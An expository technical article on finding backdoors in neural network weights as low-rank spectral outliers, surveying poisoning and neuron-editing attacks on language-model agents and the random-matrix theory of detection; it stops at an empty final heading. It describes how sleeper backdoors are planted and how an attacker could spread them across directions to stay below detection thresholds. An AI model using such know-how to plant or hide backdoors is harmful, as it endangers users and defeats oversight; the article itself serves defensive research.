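# Detecting backdoors as low-rank outliers in neural network weights

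## Backdoors, weight matrices and the idea of a spectral test

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be an odd pixel in a photograph, a phrase in a prompt or a date. Without it, the model behaves as its users expect. Ordinary testing rarely reveals a backdoor because the tester would have to include the trigger by chance. If a language model's backdoor stays dormant through ordinary use and testing, it is called a sleeper behaviour, and the model is called a "sleeper agent". Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as one that has learned a conditional instruction. It also cites work by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour.

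Spectral detection is an attempt to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. A neural network stores what it has learned in weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and a defender can split any matrix into directions ranked by strength. If a backdoor sits in a few directions that are strong enough, the defender might be able to find it from the weights alone. But a strong direction proves only that the matrix contains structure, not that someone planted it or that it is harmful. Training a model on French cookery also adds structure, without anyone planting a backdoor, and some owners plant harmless backdoors in their own models as watermarks.

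### How a backdoor gets in

The best-studied way to insert a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker slips altered examples into the training data and the victim trains the model. A very small share of poisoned data can be enough. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three language models on a corpus with 0.1% poison, then turned each into a command-line agent using an unpoisoned pipeline. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, executed the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally on clean inputs. Some attacks still succeeded at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%.

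An attacker can also attack later, during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general base model into a specialised one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cites studies in which a backdoor in a pretrained model persisted through fine-tuning and carried over to new tasks. People who never train a model are also at risk, because they download datasets and checkpoints (the files that store a model's weights) from strangers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

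The third route is to edit the weights directly instead of training the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents a case from November 2026 in which researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper by changing fewer than ten neurons. Their method, Lazarus, takes neurons that rarely fire, sets them to fire only on a trigger string, and makes each one force one token (a word or piece of a word) of the attacker's command into the output. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports that, in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the team edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer and tuned them on 23 example sessions. The model then produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of the trigger-free sessions the team checked. An insider, a thief with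 a stolen account, or anyone who publishes a modified model on a public hub could make such an edit. Microsoft has not seen attackers use this method.

### Singular values in a small example

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix W as a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction of length one, and each u is an output direction of length one. The matrix maps each v to the matching u, multiplied by σ. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The σ's are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest, and the u's and v's are the left and right singular vectors. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero. Its energy (the squared Frobenius norm) is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values.

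Subtracting a base model's matrix from the same matrix after fine-tuning gives the weight difference, ΔW. Here is an invented layer with two inputs and two outputs, where a real one has thousands of each:

| | First row | Second row | Singular values | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8, 0 | 0, 6 | 8 and 6 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned model | 9.1, −0.9 | 0.9, 4.9 | 9.16 and 4.96 | 108.44 |
| Weight difference | 1.1, −0.9 | 0.9, −1.1 | 2 and 0.2 | 4.04 |

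The fine-tuned matrix's singular values look ordinary, and each differs from the base model's 8 and 6 by only about one. The difference between the two matrices is much more lopsided, with one direction holding 4/4.04, or 99%, of its energy. No single entry shows this, since all four are about the same size. Strictly, the difference has rank two, but dropping the weaker term barely changes it and leaves a rank-one matrix with two identical rows, (1, −1).

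Multiplying the weight difference by the input (1, −1) gives (2, 2). Multiplying it by (1, 1), an input of the same length, gives (0.2, −0.2), which is ten times smaller. If this layer represents a trigger as (1, −1), and (2, 2) pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen answer, then the table contains a small backdoor.

In a matrix of realistic size, most singular values form a dense cluster called the bulk, which noise or diffuse training produces. A planted or learned direction added to the bulk is called a spike. A spike becomes an outlier if its singular value lies outside the bulk. Random-matrix theory gives the minimum strength a spike needs for this to happen, called the visibility threshold.

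### Why a backdoor might be low-rank, and why it might not

A single term σuvᵀ measures how much of v is in an input x, multiplies that by σ, and adds that much of u to the output. Researchers say that it reads v and writes u. A backdoor has the same form, since it responds to one trigger with one behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies this picture to the matrices that write into a language model's running internal state. If training on poisoned data has made a handful of hidden units push the model towards the attacker's answer, the weight difference should have a large singular value, with those units prominent in v and the direction of the push in u.

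Lazarus makes a low-rank change to the weights almost by construction. Editing a neuron changes one row or one column of each matrix it touches, so editing seven neurons changes a matrix by a term of rank at most seven, however large the matrix is.

The argument is less direct for poisoned training data, but one simple case can be solved exactly. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) take random data with labels of +1 and −1, add a fixed pattern to some of the −1 examples, and flip their labels to +1. This adds a rank-one term to the data matrix, equal to the pattern times a list of which examples carry it. They then fit a linear regression and prove that, for large datasets, the overlap of the fitted weights with any fixed direction is proportional to that direction's overlap with the pattern, so the weights have picked up the trigger. Without regularisation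 (a penalty on large weights), and with more examples than input dimensions, the average output on a new triggered input is 2s/(1 + s), where s is the poisoned share of the data times the squared strength of the pattern. A pattern of strength 10 in 1% of the data gives s = 1 and an average output of 1, which is the attacker's target label. In a regression on images of handwritten digits, the large new weights appeared on the trigger's pixels and in the row for the target class, and a change to one row of a matrix has rank one.

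A backdoor does not necessarily appear as a low-rank change to the weights. A deep network has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and training can spread a backdoor across them, since a small push in each of thirty layers can add up to the same behaviour. The training method also seems to matter. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, with LoRA, which saves computing resources by restricting each change to low rank. Full fine-tuning gave the cleaner signal, although one might expect LoRA's restriction to concentrate it, and the trigger also had more effect on behaviour (+100% against +60%). The paper's tentative explanation is that full fine-tuning can find a single clean direction, while LoRA may have to spread the backdoor over the few directions it has. This is only indirect evidence about weights, because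 the experiment measured activations (the numbers inside a running model).

A low-rank backdoor also need not have a large σ. A rank-one term pushes the output by σ times the amount of v in the input, so a trigger that already produces a large activation along v needs only a small σ. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the backdoor to pass it, therefore has a reason to look for such a trigger.

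Fine-tuning without a backdoor also produces weight updates with dominant directions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) starts from the observation that "a trigger has to be written somewhere" and looks for the token that the weight difference acts on most strongly. A raw ranking was unreliable because the scores depend mainly on how well each token lines up with the update's dominant directions, which varies by orders of magnitude across the vocabulary. That alignment comes from the base model, so every fine-tune of that model shares it, with or without a backdoor.

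### What the defender has to work with

What a spectral test can detect depends on what the defender can compare the suspect network with. A defender who has only the weights is in the hardest position. They can compute every singular value of every matrix, but must rely on theory or general experience of trained networks to judge which values are unusual. In the small example, this defender sees the values 9.16 and 4.96 and can't tell from them whether the network has a backdoor.

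A defender who also has the base model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's, which reveals the 2 and the 0.2. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update, because legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly while implanted neurons show up as large changes to a few weight vectors. But if the attacker tampered with the base model, the backdoor is in both matrices and cancels out, and if the publisher names the wrong base, the difference includes many changes unrelated to the fine-tuning. Even the right base may not be enough. The token-ranking method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* needs at least five clean models besides the reference to establish what a normal score looks like.

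Users often download a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that changes each weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, instead of a whole model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 stores about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. The defender can get the weight difference from the adapter alone, without the base model. But every adapter has low rank by design, including the harmless ones, so a detector has to examine finer detail, such as how the energy divides among the sixteen directions.

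In the last position, a laboratory has many models that it knows to be clean or backdoored, so it can measure spectral features on all of them and fit a classifier. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, and guessing gives 0.5. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, which can matter more than the AUC for anyone screening a public hub. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a false positive rate of 5% means about fifty false alarms for every real case. The classifier has also learned only from the backdoors that the laboratory thought to build.

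### Spectral signatures in activations

The idea of looking for backdoors in a spectrum comes from work on training data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes a user who trains an image classifier on data from an outside source. An attacker has added, say, 250 pictures of planes to the data, each with one altered pixel and the label "bird". The user has all the data but does not know which pictures the attacker added.

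Finding the trigger's direction would have been easy if the user had known the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) does it by averaging one layer's activations over images with the trigger, subtracting the average over the same images without it, and scaling the result to length one. Tran and colleagues had to find a similar direction without knowing the trigger. Their procedure trains the network on the suspect data and then, for each label, collects the activation vectors of all examples at a late layer. It subtracts their mean and finds the top singular vector of the centered data. Each example's outlier score is its squared component along that vector. The user deletes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the maximum number that might be poisoned, and retrains from scratch.

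This works because poisoning adds a rank-one term to the covariance. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples under a label are poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the clean mean and the poisoned mean. The covariance of the mixture is then a weighted average of the two groups' covariances plus ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, which adds variance only along Δ. If neither group has variance above σ² in any direction (σ here is a standard deviation, not a singular value), and the squared length of Δ is at least 6σ²/ε, then the top direction provably separates nearly all the poisoned examples from nearly all the clean ones. With 5% poison, this condition requires the two means to be at least about eleven standard deviations apart. That is demanding, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and the constant in the proof is not optimized.

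Trained networks came close enough to it in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label, adding poisoned cars to the cats raised the top singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. Adding poisoned planes to the birds raised the top value from 1,194 to 1,613. In the weakest case among the main results, with 5% poison under the label "bird", the trigger worked on 74.2% of test images. The filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures, but after retraining the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time, against 1.2% for a network that had never seen poison. In most other runs the filter missed ten or fewer. It also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to make the clean examples more varied. It failed on raw pixels, where natural variation obscures the trigger. The signal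 appears in the activations because the network learns to amplify whatever predicts the label, which for the poisoned pictures is the trigger.

A test on weights applies the same mathematics as the 2018 method to a different matrix. In the 2018 method, each row represents a training example, so an outlier points to specific images that the user can delete. In a weight matrix, the rows and columns correspond to output and input directions, so an outlier points to a pair of directions. The weight test doesn't require data, the trigger or running the model, so it suits someone who has downloaded a checkpoint and has no access to its training data. Success on one spectrum also doesn't imply success on another. Granziol and Flynn studied the curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights, where earlier work had expected poisoning to leave sharp outliers. They argue that in linear regression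 it should leave none, because the effect shrinks with both the share of poisoned data and the size of the trigger.

The weight test also lacks the baseline that Tran and colleagues had. They had thousands of clean examples under each label to show what was normal, and the poisoned ones stood out against them. With only one weight matrix to examine, the defender has to get a standard of normality from somewhere else.

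## When a planted direction rises above random noise

A defender with one matrix and no clean examples can still compare it with a calculation. Random-matrix theory predicts the singular values of a matrix that contains only noise, so a singular value outside the predicted range is evidence of structure. The standard model is noise with one direction added:

ΔW = N + βabᵀ

Here ΔW has p rows and q columns, transposed if necessary so that p is at least as large as q. The entries of N are independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The vectors a and b have length one, and β is the singular value that the planted term would have on its own. Gupta (2026), in *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, applies this model to the weight difference, with N as the diffuse part of the update. Gupta avoids applying it to the trained weights because their spectra have heavy tails that don't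 fit the model.

### Where the noise ends

An attention matrix in a typical language model with 7 billion parameters is 4,096 by 4,096. If a matrix of that size is pure noise, with entries of standard deviation s, an input of length one chosen in advance produces an output of length close to s√p, which is 64s. The top singular vector is the input that this particular noise stretches the most. Because there are 4,096 dimensions to choose from, its output is about twice as long, at 128s.

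Marchenko and Pastur worked out the whole distribution in 1967. Their law describes the eigenvalues of the matrix C = ΔWᵀΔW/p, which are the squared singular values of ΔW divided by p. Write γ = q/p for the aspect ratio. As the matrix grows with γ fixed, the eigenvalues of pure noise fill the interval from x₋ = s²(1 − √γ)² to x₊ = s²(1 + √γ)², with density

f(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πγs²x)

and the density outside the interval is zero. In terms of singular values, the bulk runs from s(√p − √q) to s(√p + √q). For a square matrix it starts at zero, and a histogram of the singular values has the shape of a quarter circle.

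To use the law, a defender needs to know s. Gupta recommends estimating it from the median eigenvalue rather than the total energy, because a strong spike adds to the energy but barely moves the median. In the square example, half of the noise's singular values lie below 51.7s, so dividing the observed median singular value by 51.7 estimates s.

### The visibility threshold

A planted direction changes the top of this spectrum only if it is strong enough. The usual measure of its strength is θ = β²/(ps²), the extra variance along b as a multiple of the noise variance. The noise contributes s² to the average squared component along b across the rows of ΔW, and the planted term contributes β²/p.

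In 2005, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found how strong a planted direction must be to rise above random noise, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. They studied a table of data in which each row is a sample and each column is a variable, with equal variance in all but a few directions. For large tables, the largest eigenvalue separates from the bulk if and only if one of these exceptional directions has θ > √γ. Otherwise, it converges to the same edge as for pure noise. They proved this for complex Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data, which later work confirmed. They said they had no intuitive explanation for the critical value. Statisticians now call this change the BBP transition, after their initials.

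A weight difference is not quite a table of samples, since its planted term is a fixed matrix instead of extra randomness in the rows. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, treated this case directly and found the same threshold. Their proof also shows where it comes from. Measure singular values in units of s√p, and pick a point z beyond the edge of the noise. Average z/(z² − t²) over the noise's q singular values t, take the average again after adding p − q zeros to the list, and multiply the two averages to get D(z). The planted term produces a singular value at z exactly when

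D(z) = 1/θ

D(z) is largest at the edge of the bulk, where it equals 1/√γ, and it falls towards zero further out. If θ is greater than √γ, then 1/θ is less than 1/√γ, and the equation D(z) = 1/θ has exactly one solution beyond the edge. If θ is smaller, it has no solution there, and no outlier appears.

D(z) stays finite at the edge only because the noise's singular values become sparser near it. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi contrast this with a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. For that matrix, D(z) grows without limit near the edge, so there is no threshold. Even a planted term of strength 0.1 moves the top singular value to 1.05.

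In terms of the weights, the condition θ > √γ becomes β > s(pq)^(1/4). In the square example, a planted direction becomes visible above a strength of 64s. At that strength its energy is 4,096s², about 0.02% of the noise energy of 16.8 million s². This fraction is 1/√(pq) for any shape, so proportionally smaller changes are detectable in larger matrices. A feed-forward matrix of 11,008 by 4,096, from the same kind of model, has its noise edge at 168.9s and its threshold at 81.9s, where the planted direction has 0.015% of the noise energy.

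### What an outlier reveals

Above the threshold, the top eigenvalue of C settles at

λ = s²(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ)

Suppose θ = 2 in the square example, so β = 90.5s. The top eigenvalue is then 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 in units of s², while the edge of the bulk is 4. The corresponding singular values are 135.8s and 128s. The observed singular value is 1.5 times the planted one because the noise adds to the stretch along the planted direction. For the same reason, a planted term of 65s, which alone would be in the middle of the bulk, can produce a singular value just past 128s. A defender can correct for this inflation by solving the formula for θ.

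The outlier's singular vector gives an estimate of the planted direction. If v̂ is the top right singular vector, its squared overlap with b approaches

(v̂ · b)² = (1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ)

An overlap of 1 means the two directions are identical. At θ = 2 in the square example it is 0.5, which is large compared with the squared overlap of about 0.0002 between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The overlap shrinks to zero as θ falls to the threshold. Below the threshold, the top singular vector comes from the noise, and the defender can learn nothing about b from it.

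For the left singular vector, which estimates a, the results of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give an overlap with the same numerator and a denominator of 1 + 1/θ. The two overlaps are equal in a square matrix, but in the feed-forward matrix at θ = 2 they are 0.76 for the direction with 4,096 dimensions and 0.60 for the one with 11,008. If the planted term is a backdoor, the defender therefore gets only an approximate estimate of what the layer responds to and what it writes. Gupta suggests pushing the running model along the recovered direction to see whether its behaviour changes.

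### The Tracy–Widom test

In a finite matrix of pure noise, the largest singular value can land slightly past the edge. For a 4,096-by-4,096 noise matrix, its median is about 127.8s, and it exceeds the edge of 128s roughly one time in six. A defender who flagged every singular value past the edge would therefore raise many false alarms. The Tracy–Widom law, a lopsided bell curve, describes how the largest eigenvalue scatters around the edge.

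Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy–Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, refined the centre and scale that turn this law into a usable test. For the squared top singular value, in units of s², they are:

centre = (√(p − ½) + √(q − ½))²

scale = (√(p − ½) + √(q − ½)) × (1/√(p − ½) + 1/√(q − ½))^(1/3)

The test flags a matrix if its squared top singular value exceeds the centre by more than 0.9793 scales for a 5% false positive rate, or 2.0234 scales for a 1% rate. In the square example, the centre is 16,382 and the scale is 40.3, so the cut-offs for the singular value itself are about 128.15s and 128.31s. A spike with θ = 2 is at 135.8s, well above both.

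The approximation works well even for small matrices. Ma simulated 40,000 noise matrices at each of several sizes. The shares above the two cut-offs were 4.9% and 1.0% for 100 by 100 matrices, and 4.7% and 1.2% for 2 by 2 matrices.

The cut-offs are so close to the edge that if the defender's estimate of s is just 0.3% too low, the 5% cut-off drops to the median of the noise, and the test flags about half of all pure-noise matrices. A model with 32 blocks and seven weight matrices in each has 224 matrices, so testing each one at 5% would give about eleven false alarms even if every weight difference were pure noise. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole model near 5%, the defender has to test each matrix at about 0.02%.

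This false positive rate is the share of pure-noise matrices that the test flags, not the share of clean models. Harmless fine-tuning can also produce a matrix that differs from noise, so experiments are needed to measure how often the test flags clean models.

The test also has limited resolution just above the threshold. Subtracting the edge from the outlier formula leaves a gap of

s²(θ − √γ)²/θ

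so a spike that barely passes the threshold produces a far smaller gap, one that shrinks with the square of the excess. The noise in the top eigenvalue is of order p^(−2/3), which means that θ has to exceed √γ by something of order p^(−1/3) before the test can pick it up. (Gupta gives p^(−2/3) for this excess, which would be right only if the gap grew in proportion to it.) In the square example the predicted outlier does not reach the 5% cut-off until θ is about 1.10, although the theoretical threshold is 1.

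### Spreading the same energy over more directions

The theory extends to several planted directions at right angles to one another, as long as there are few of them compared with the size of the matrix. Each has its own θ and has to pass the threshold by itself, so directions that are too weak do not combine to produce an outlier.

This makes the way in which an update divides its energy very important. With r planted directions of strengths θ₁ to θᵣ, the planted energy is ps²(θ₁ + … + θᵣ), so fixing the energy means fixing the sum of the θ's. Suppose that this total is 8 in the square example, which is about 0.2% of the noise energy, and split it equally:

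| Number of directions | θ of each | Planted singular value | Top observed singular value | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 181.0s | 203.6s | 0.875 |
| 2 | 4 | 128.0s | 160.0s | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 90.5s | 135.8s | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 64.0s | 128.0s | 0 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 45.3s | 128.0s | 0 |

In one direction, this energy produces an enormous outlier. Over sixteen, it produces none, although the matrix has changed by exactly the same amount. (The overlap in the table is with all the planted directions together. When their strengths are equal, the spectrum reveals the space they span but not the individual directions.)

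Gupta states the result as a critical rank. If the θ's add up to τ and the split is equal, each direction has strength τ/r, and an outlier appears only if

r < τ/√γ

For a total of 8 in a square matrix, the critical rank is 8. A smaller γ raises the critical rank. With a total of 16, Gupta gives a critical rank of 16 for the square attention matrices and 26.2 for the feed-forward ones, so an update has to be spread across more directions to disappear into the noise in the feed-forward layers.

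High rank alone does not hide an update. If one of sixteen directions has θ = 2 and the other fifteen share the remaining 6, that direction still stands out. An equal split hides the update best because it makes the largest θ as small as possible.

Gupta builds a detector on this result, assuming that harmful fine-tuning concentrates its energy in a few directions while benign fine-tuning of equal energy spreads it over many. Gupta has not tested the part about benign fine-tuning, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect such a difference.

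### Below the threshold

Below the threshold, the top eigenvalue is useless for detecting a planted direction, but the rest of the spectrum still contains some evidence. A Tracy–Widom test of the top eigenvalue at the 5% level flags 5% of matrices with a planted direction, the same rate as for pure noise. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, agree that the top eigenvalue doesn't help there, but they call it "overly pessimistic" to conclude, as some earlier authors did, that reliable detection from eigenvalues is impossible below the threshold.

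To extract it, they used a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed eigenvalues are with a planted direction and without one. Below the threshold, with s = 1, this ratio depends mainly on a sum over all the eigenvalues,

Σ ln(z₀ − λⱼ), where z₀ = (1 + θ)(γ + θ)/θ

The point z₀ is where the outlier formula would put the top eigenvalue if the formula still applied. For θ = 0.5 in a square matrix, z₀ is 4.5, well outside the bulk. No eigenvalue appears there, but a weak planted direction very slightly shifts the distribution of eigenvalues inside the bulk, and the sum adds up those shifts.

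For a single direction, the gain over chance is small. In a square matrix with unknown noise variance, their formula for the best possible test at the 5% level gives a detection rate of 6.6% at θ = 0.5, 16% at θ = 0.9 and 33% at θ = 0.99. The rate approaches 100% only when θ is extremely close to the threshold. Knowing the noise variance exactly would raise the rate at θ = 0.9 to 23%.

The result is quite different with many weak directions. *Signal Detection in High Dimension* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2012) extends the formulas to that case. For the sixteen directions of strength 0.5 in the table, the best test of the whole spectrum detects them 71% of the time at the 5% level, while Tracy–Widom tests still detect them only 5% of the time. Spreading a planted signal's energy over many directions therefore hides it much better from a search for outliers than from a test of the whole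 spectrum.

A simple test published by the statistician S. John in 1971 has a detection rate of 64%, close to that of the best test here. It measures how uneven the eigenvalues are. The test divides each eigenvalue by their average, subtracts 1 and squares the result, then multiplies the mean of these squares by p and subtracts q. For pure Gaussian noise, the final number has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, whatever the size of the matrix. Planted directions below the threshold raise the mean by the sum of their θ² divided by γ. Sixteen directions with θ = 0.5 raise it from 1 to 5, which is above the 5% cut-off of 4.3.

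The same calculation shows that an attacker would have to spread a backdoor over more directions to evade the best test than to eliminate outliers. If r directions share a fixed total strength τ equally, the mean rises by τ²/(rγ), so doubling the number of directions halves this increase. In the square example with τ = 8, outliers vanish at eight directions, but the best test's detection rate is still 71% at sixteen, falling to 27% at thirty-two and 13% at sixty-four.

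A practical test doesn't require knowing what the planted directions look like. Jung, Chung and Lee (2023), in *Detection problems in the spiked matrix models*, constructed such a test from a sum over the whole spectrum. Their model includes a rectangular noise matrix plus a planted one, which is the relevant case for weights. They also proved that detection gets easier as the number of directions rises. This is consistent with the previous paragraph because they hold the strength of each direction fixed, so adding directions also adds energy.

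Jung and colleagues found another way to lower the threshold, which works only if the noise is not Gaussian. If the noise entries have a known density g, replacing each entry x of the matrix by −g′(x)/g(x) before computing the singular values lowers the threshold from √γ to √γ/F. Here F is the Fisher information of the noise, which equals 1 for Gaussian noise of unit variance and is larger for any other distribution with the same variance. With logistic noise, which looks like a Gaussian with slightly heavier tails, the transformation shrinks the extreme entries and lowers the threshold by about 9%. The method requires the planted directions to be spread over many coordinates, so that they change each entry by much less than the noise does.

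If a planted direction's strength is a fixed distance below a test's threshold, none of these tests becomes reliable as the matrix grows. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (2025) summarises proofs that no statistic can reliably detect a planted direction below the BBP threshold when the noise is Gaussian and the direction spreads over all the coordinates without any special pattern. Sparse directions, which have few non-zero entries, are an exception, but the known methods for finding them below the threshold need an exhaustive search that takes exponential time.

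The sums over the spectrum may also be the best tests a defender can run with realistic computing power. Nagda and Wein (2026), in *From Weak to Strong Testing in Gaussian Models*, studied the symmetric version of the problem, where researchers conjecture that reliable detection below the threshold takes exponential time. They proved that if this conjecture is true, one particular sum over the spectrum gives the best trade-off between missed spikes and false alarms of any efficient test.

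### What the theory assumes about the noise

These results assume that the noise entries are independent, which is unlikely in a real weight difference. Each training step changes a weight matrix by a sum of terms, each the product of an error signal and an input to the layer. If the layer's inputs tend to share a direction, the updates will be larger along that direction too, whatever the training data is about. This produces noise with extra variance along one direction, which is the model that Baik and colleagues analysed in 2005. The singular values alone therefore cannot distinguish an outlier caused by correlated noise from one caused by a planted direction.

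Unequal variances also cause false positives. If the noise is independent but the column variances have a standard deviation of 7% around their average, the edge of the bulk moves outwards enough for a 5% Tracy–Widom test to flag about half of all pure-noise matrices. John's test is even more sensitive, since a spread of only 3% raises its mean by 4, as much as the sixteen planted directions did. Independent noise from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, raises the mean by 3. The high detection rates below the threshold therefore depend on a noise model accurate to a fraction of a percent.

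For symmetric matrices, the threshold also moves when the noise variance itself varies at random from entry to entry. *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model* (2026) calculated that it rose in most of the cases examined, making a planted direction harder to see, but fell in some. The formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi can handle bulks of other shapes, since D(z) needs only the noise's singular values, but the defender has to know what those values would be without the planted term.

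One alternative is to estimate the noise from the matrix itself. Gupta proposes randomly shuffling the entries of ΔW, or randomly flipping their signs, and recomputing the top singular value many times. Both methods destroy most planted patterns while keeping the sizes of the entries, and neither requires Gaussian noise. But shuffling evens out the variances of the rows and columns, so a clean matrix with a few noisy rows will look suspicious. Flipping signs preserves each row's energy, which avoids that false alarm but misses a backdoor confined to a single row. An edit to one neuron, like those in the Lazarus attack, can have that form, and its large row would produce nearly the same top singular value after every flip.

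The assumption that matrices are large matters less. Ma's simulations show that the noise cut-offs are accurate even for matrices far smaller than a language model's weight matrices, and the main effect of finite size is the blurred zone just above the threshold. The theorems on outliers also assume that the number of planted directions stays fixed as the matrix grows. For symmetric matrices, *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) cites evidence that the same threshold applies to each direction as long as their number grows more slowly than the matrix. Sixteen directions among 4,096 should be few enough, but an update that changes a thousand directions at once may not meet this condition, and its signal is then much harder to separate from its noise.

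## What the spectra of trained weights look like

The Tracy–Widom test compares a matrix with pure noise. This comparison is fair before training, when each weight matrix contains independent random numbers and its singular values closely follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Trained matrices are no longer pure noise. Researchers who measured them disagree about the shape of the spectrum, but all found large singular values that noise cannot explain, even in ordinary models with no known backdoor.

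### Heavy tails, or a bulk with outliers

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W, in well-known image and language models. The oldest design was LeNet5, a digit recogniser from the 1990s that they retrained. Its spectrum looks much like that of noise with a few directions added. In a layer of 2,450 by 500 weights, the bulk ended at an eigenvalue of about 3.5, a few eigenvalues reached as far as 5, and clear outliers continued to about 25, roughly seven times the bulk edge. For a matrix of this shape, the 5% Tracy–Widom cut-off is less than 1% above the edge, so the test would flag this layer even though it is harmless.

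The spectra of larger networks had no clear edge. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the eigenvalues thinned out gradually, and for one layer Martin and Mahoney could not find a noise distribution that fitted even the bulk. They described such spectra as heavy-tailed and fitted them with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues falls as a fixed power of their size. The exponent for that layer was 2.25, so doubling a cut-off still leaves about 42% of the eigenvalues that were above it. More than 80% of the 106 layers they fitted had exponents between 2 and 4. They concluded that no single eigenvalue size separates signal from noise in large networks.

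Reducing the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) from 500 to 2, with the same data, changed the spectra of the fully connected layers in a small AlexNet from nearly random to heavy-tailed. The normal spectrum of a clean model therefore depends on training settings that someone who downloads a checkpoint may not know.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, disputed the power laws. Martin and Mahoney had compared several curves and chosen the one that fitted best. Thamm and colleagues tested whether a power law fitted at all, and rejected it in six of eight cases. They argued that most of a trained matrix is still random. The gaps between neighbouring singular values matched the distribution for random matrices in every network they tested, including large image classifiers. In most layers, the entries of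 the singular vectors also looked like Gaussian noise, except in the vectors with the largest singular values.

Neither account much helps a defender who has only one weight matrix. A heavy-tailed spectrum has no edge from which to measure an outlier, and when there is an edge, the features the network learns for its ordinary task also produce outliers beyond it.

### Counting outliers in clean networks

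Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, counted the outliers. They used three small image networks of kinds for which Thamm and colleagues had rejected heavy tails, so the noise model had a good chance of working. They estimated the noise level in two ways. One, called BEMA, matches the middle of the observed spectrum to the theoretical one, and the other smooths the histogram into a curve and fits the Marchenko–Pastur law to that. They then added a Tracy–Widom margin that only about one pure-noise matrix in ten would exceed. Some of their counts are below, with BEMA first:

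| Layer | Singular values | Outliers, handwritten digits | Outliers, CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple three-layer network, first layer | 1,024 | 51 or 47 | 226 or 260 |
| Simple three-layer network, third layer | 350 | 10 or 10 | 61 or 61 |
| LeNet, first fully connected layer | 500 | 53 or 53 | 138 or 117 |
| AlexNet, third convolutional layer | 576 | 42 or 39 | 85 or 89 |
| AlexNet, second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 11 or 11 | 10 or 10 |

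Every matrix measured had at least ten outliers. The number of outliers depended little on the choice of method and much more on the training data. The first layer of the simplest network had more than four times as many outliers after training on photographs as after training on digits. A rank-one backdoor in that layer would add one outlier to the 226 or 260 already there.

Language models also have outlier singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. In all three, the query matrices, which help determine which words the model attends to, had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, which stayed close to the noise law. In Pythia, a late block had many more large singular values than an early one. In one BERT matrix, the outliers' singular vectors aligned with the main directions of the layer's inputs, with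 overlaps above 0.5, where chance would rarely produce more than about 0.15.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, found strong isolated outliers in the attention-output matrices of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter language model. The largest singular value was 3.7 times the edge of the bulk. A defender therefore cannot rely on attention-output matrices being close to random when searching them for backdoors, and a baseline measured on one family of models may be wrong for another.

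### How a learned feature leaves the bulk

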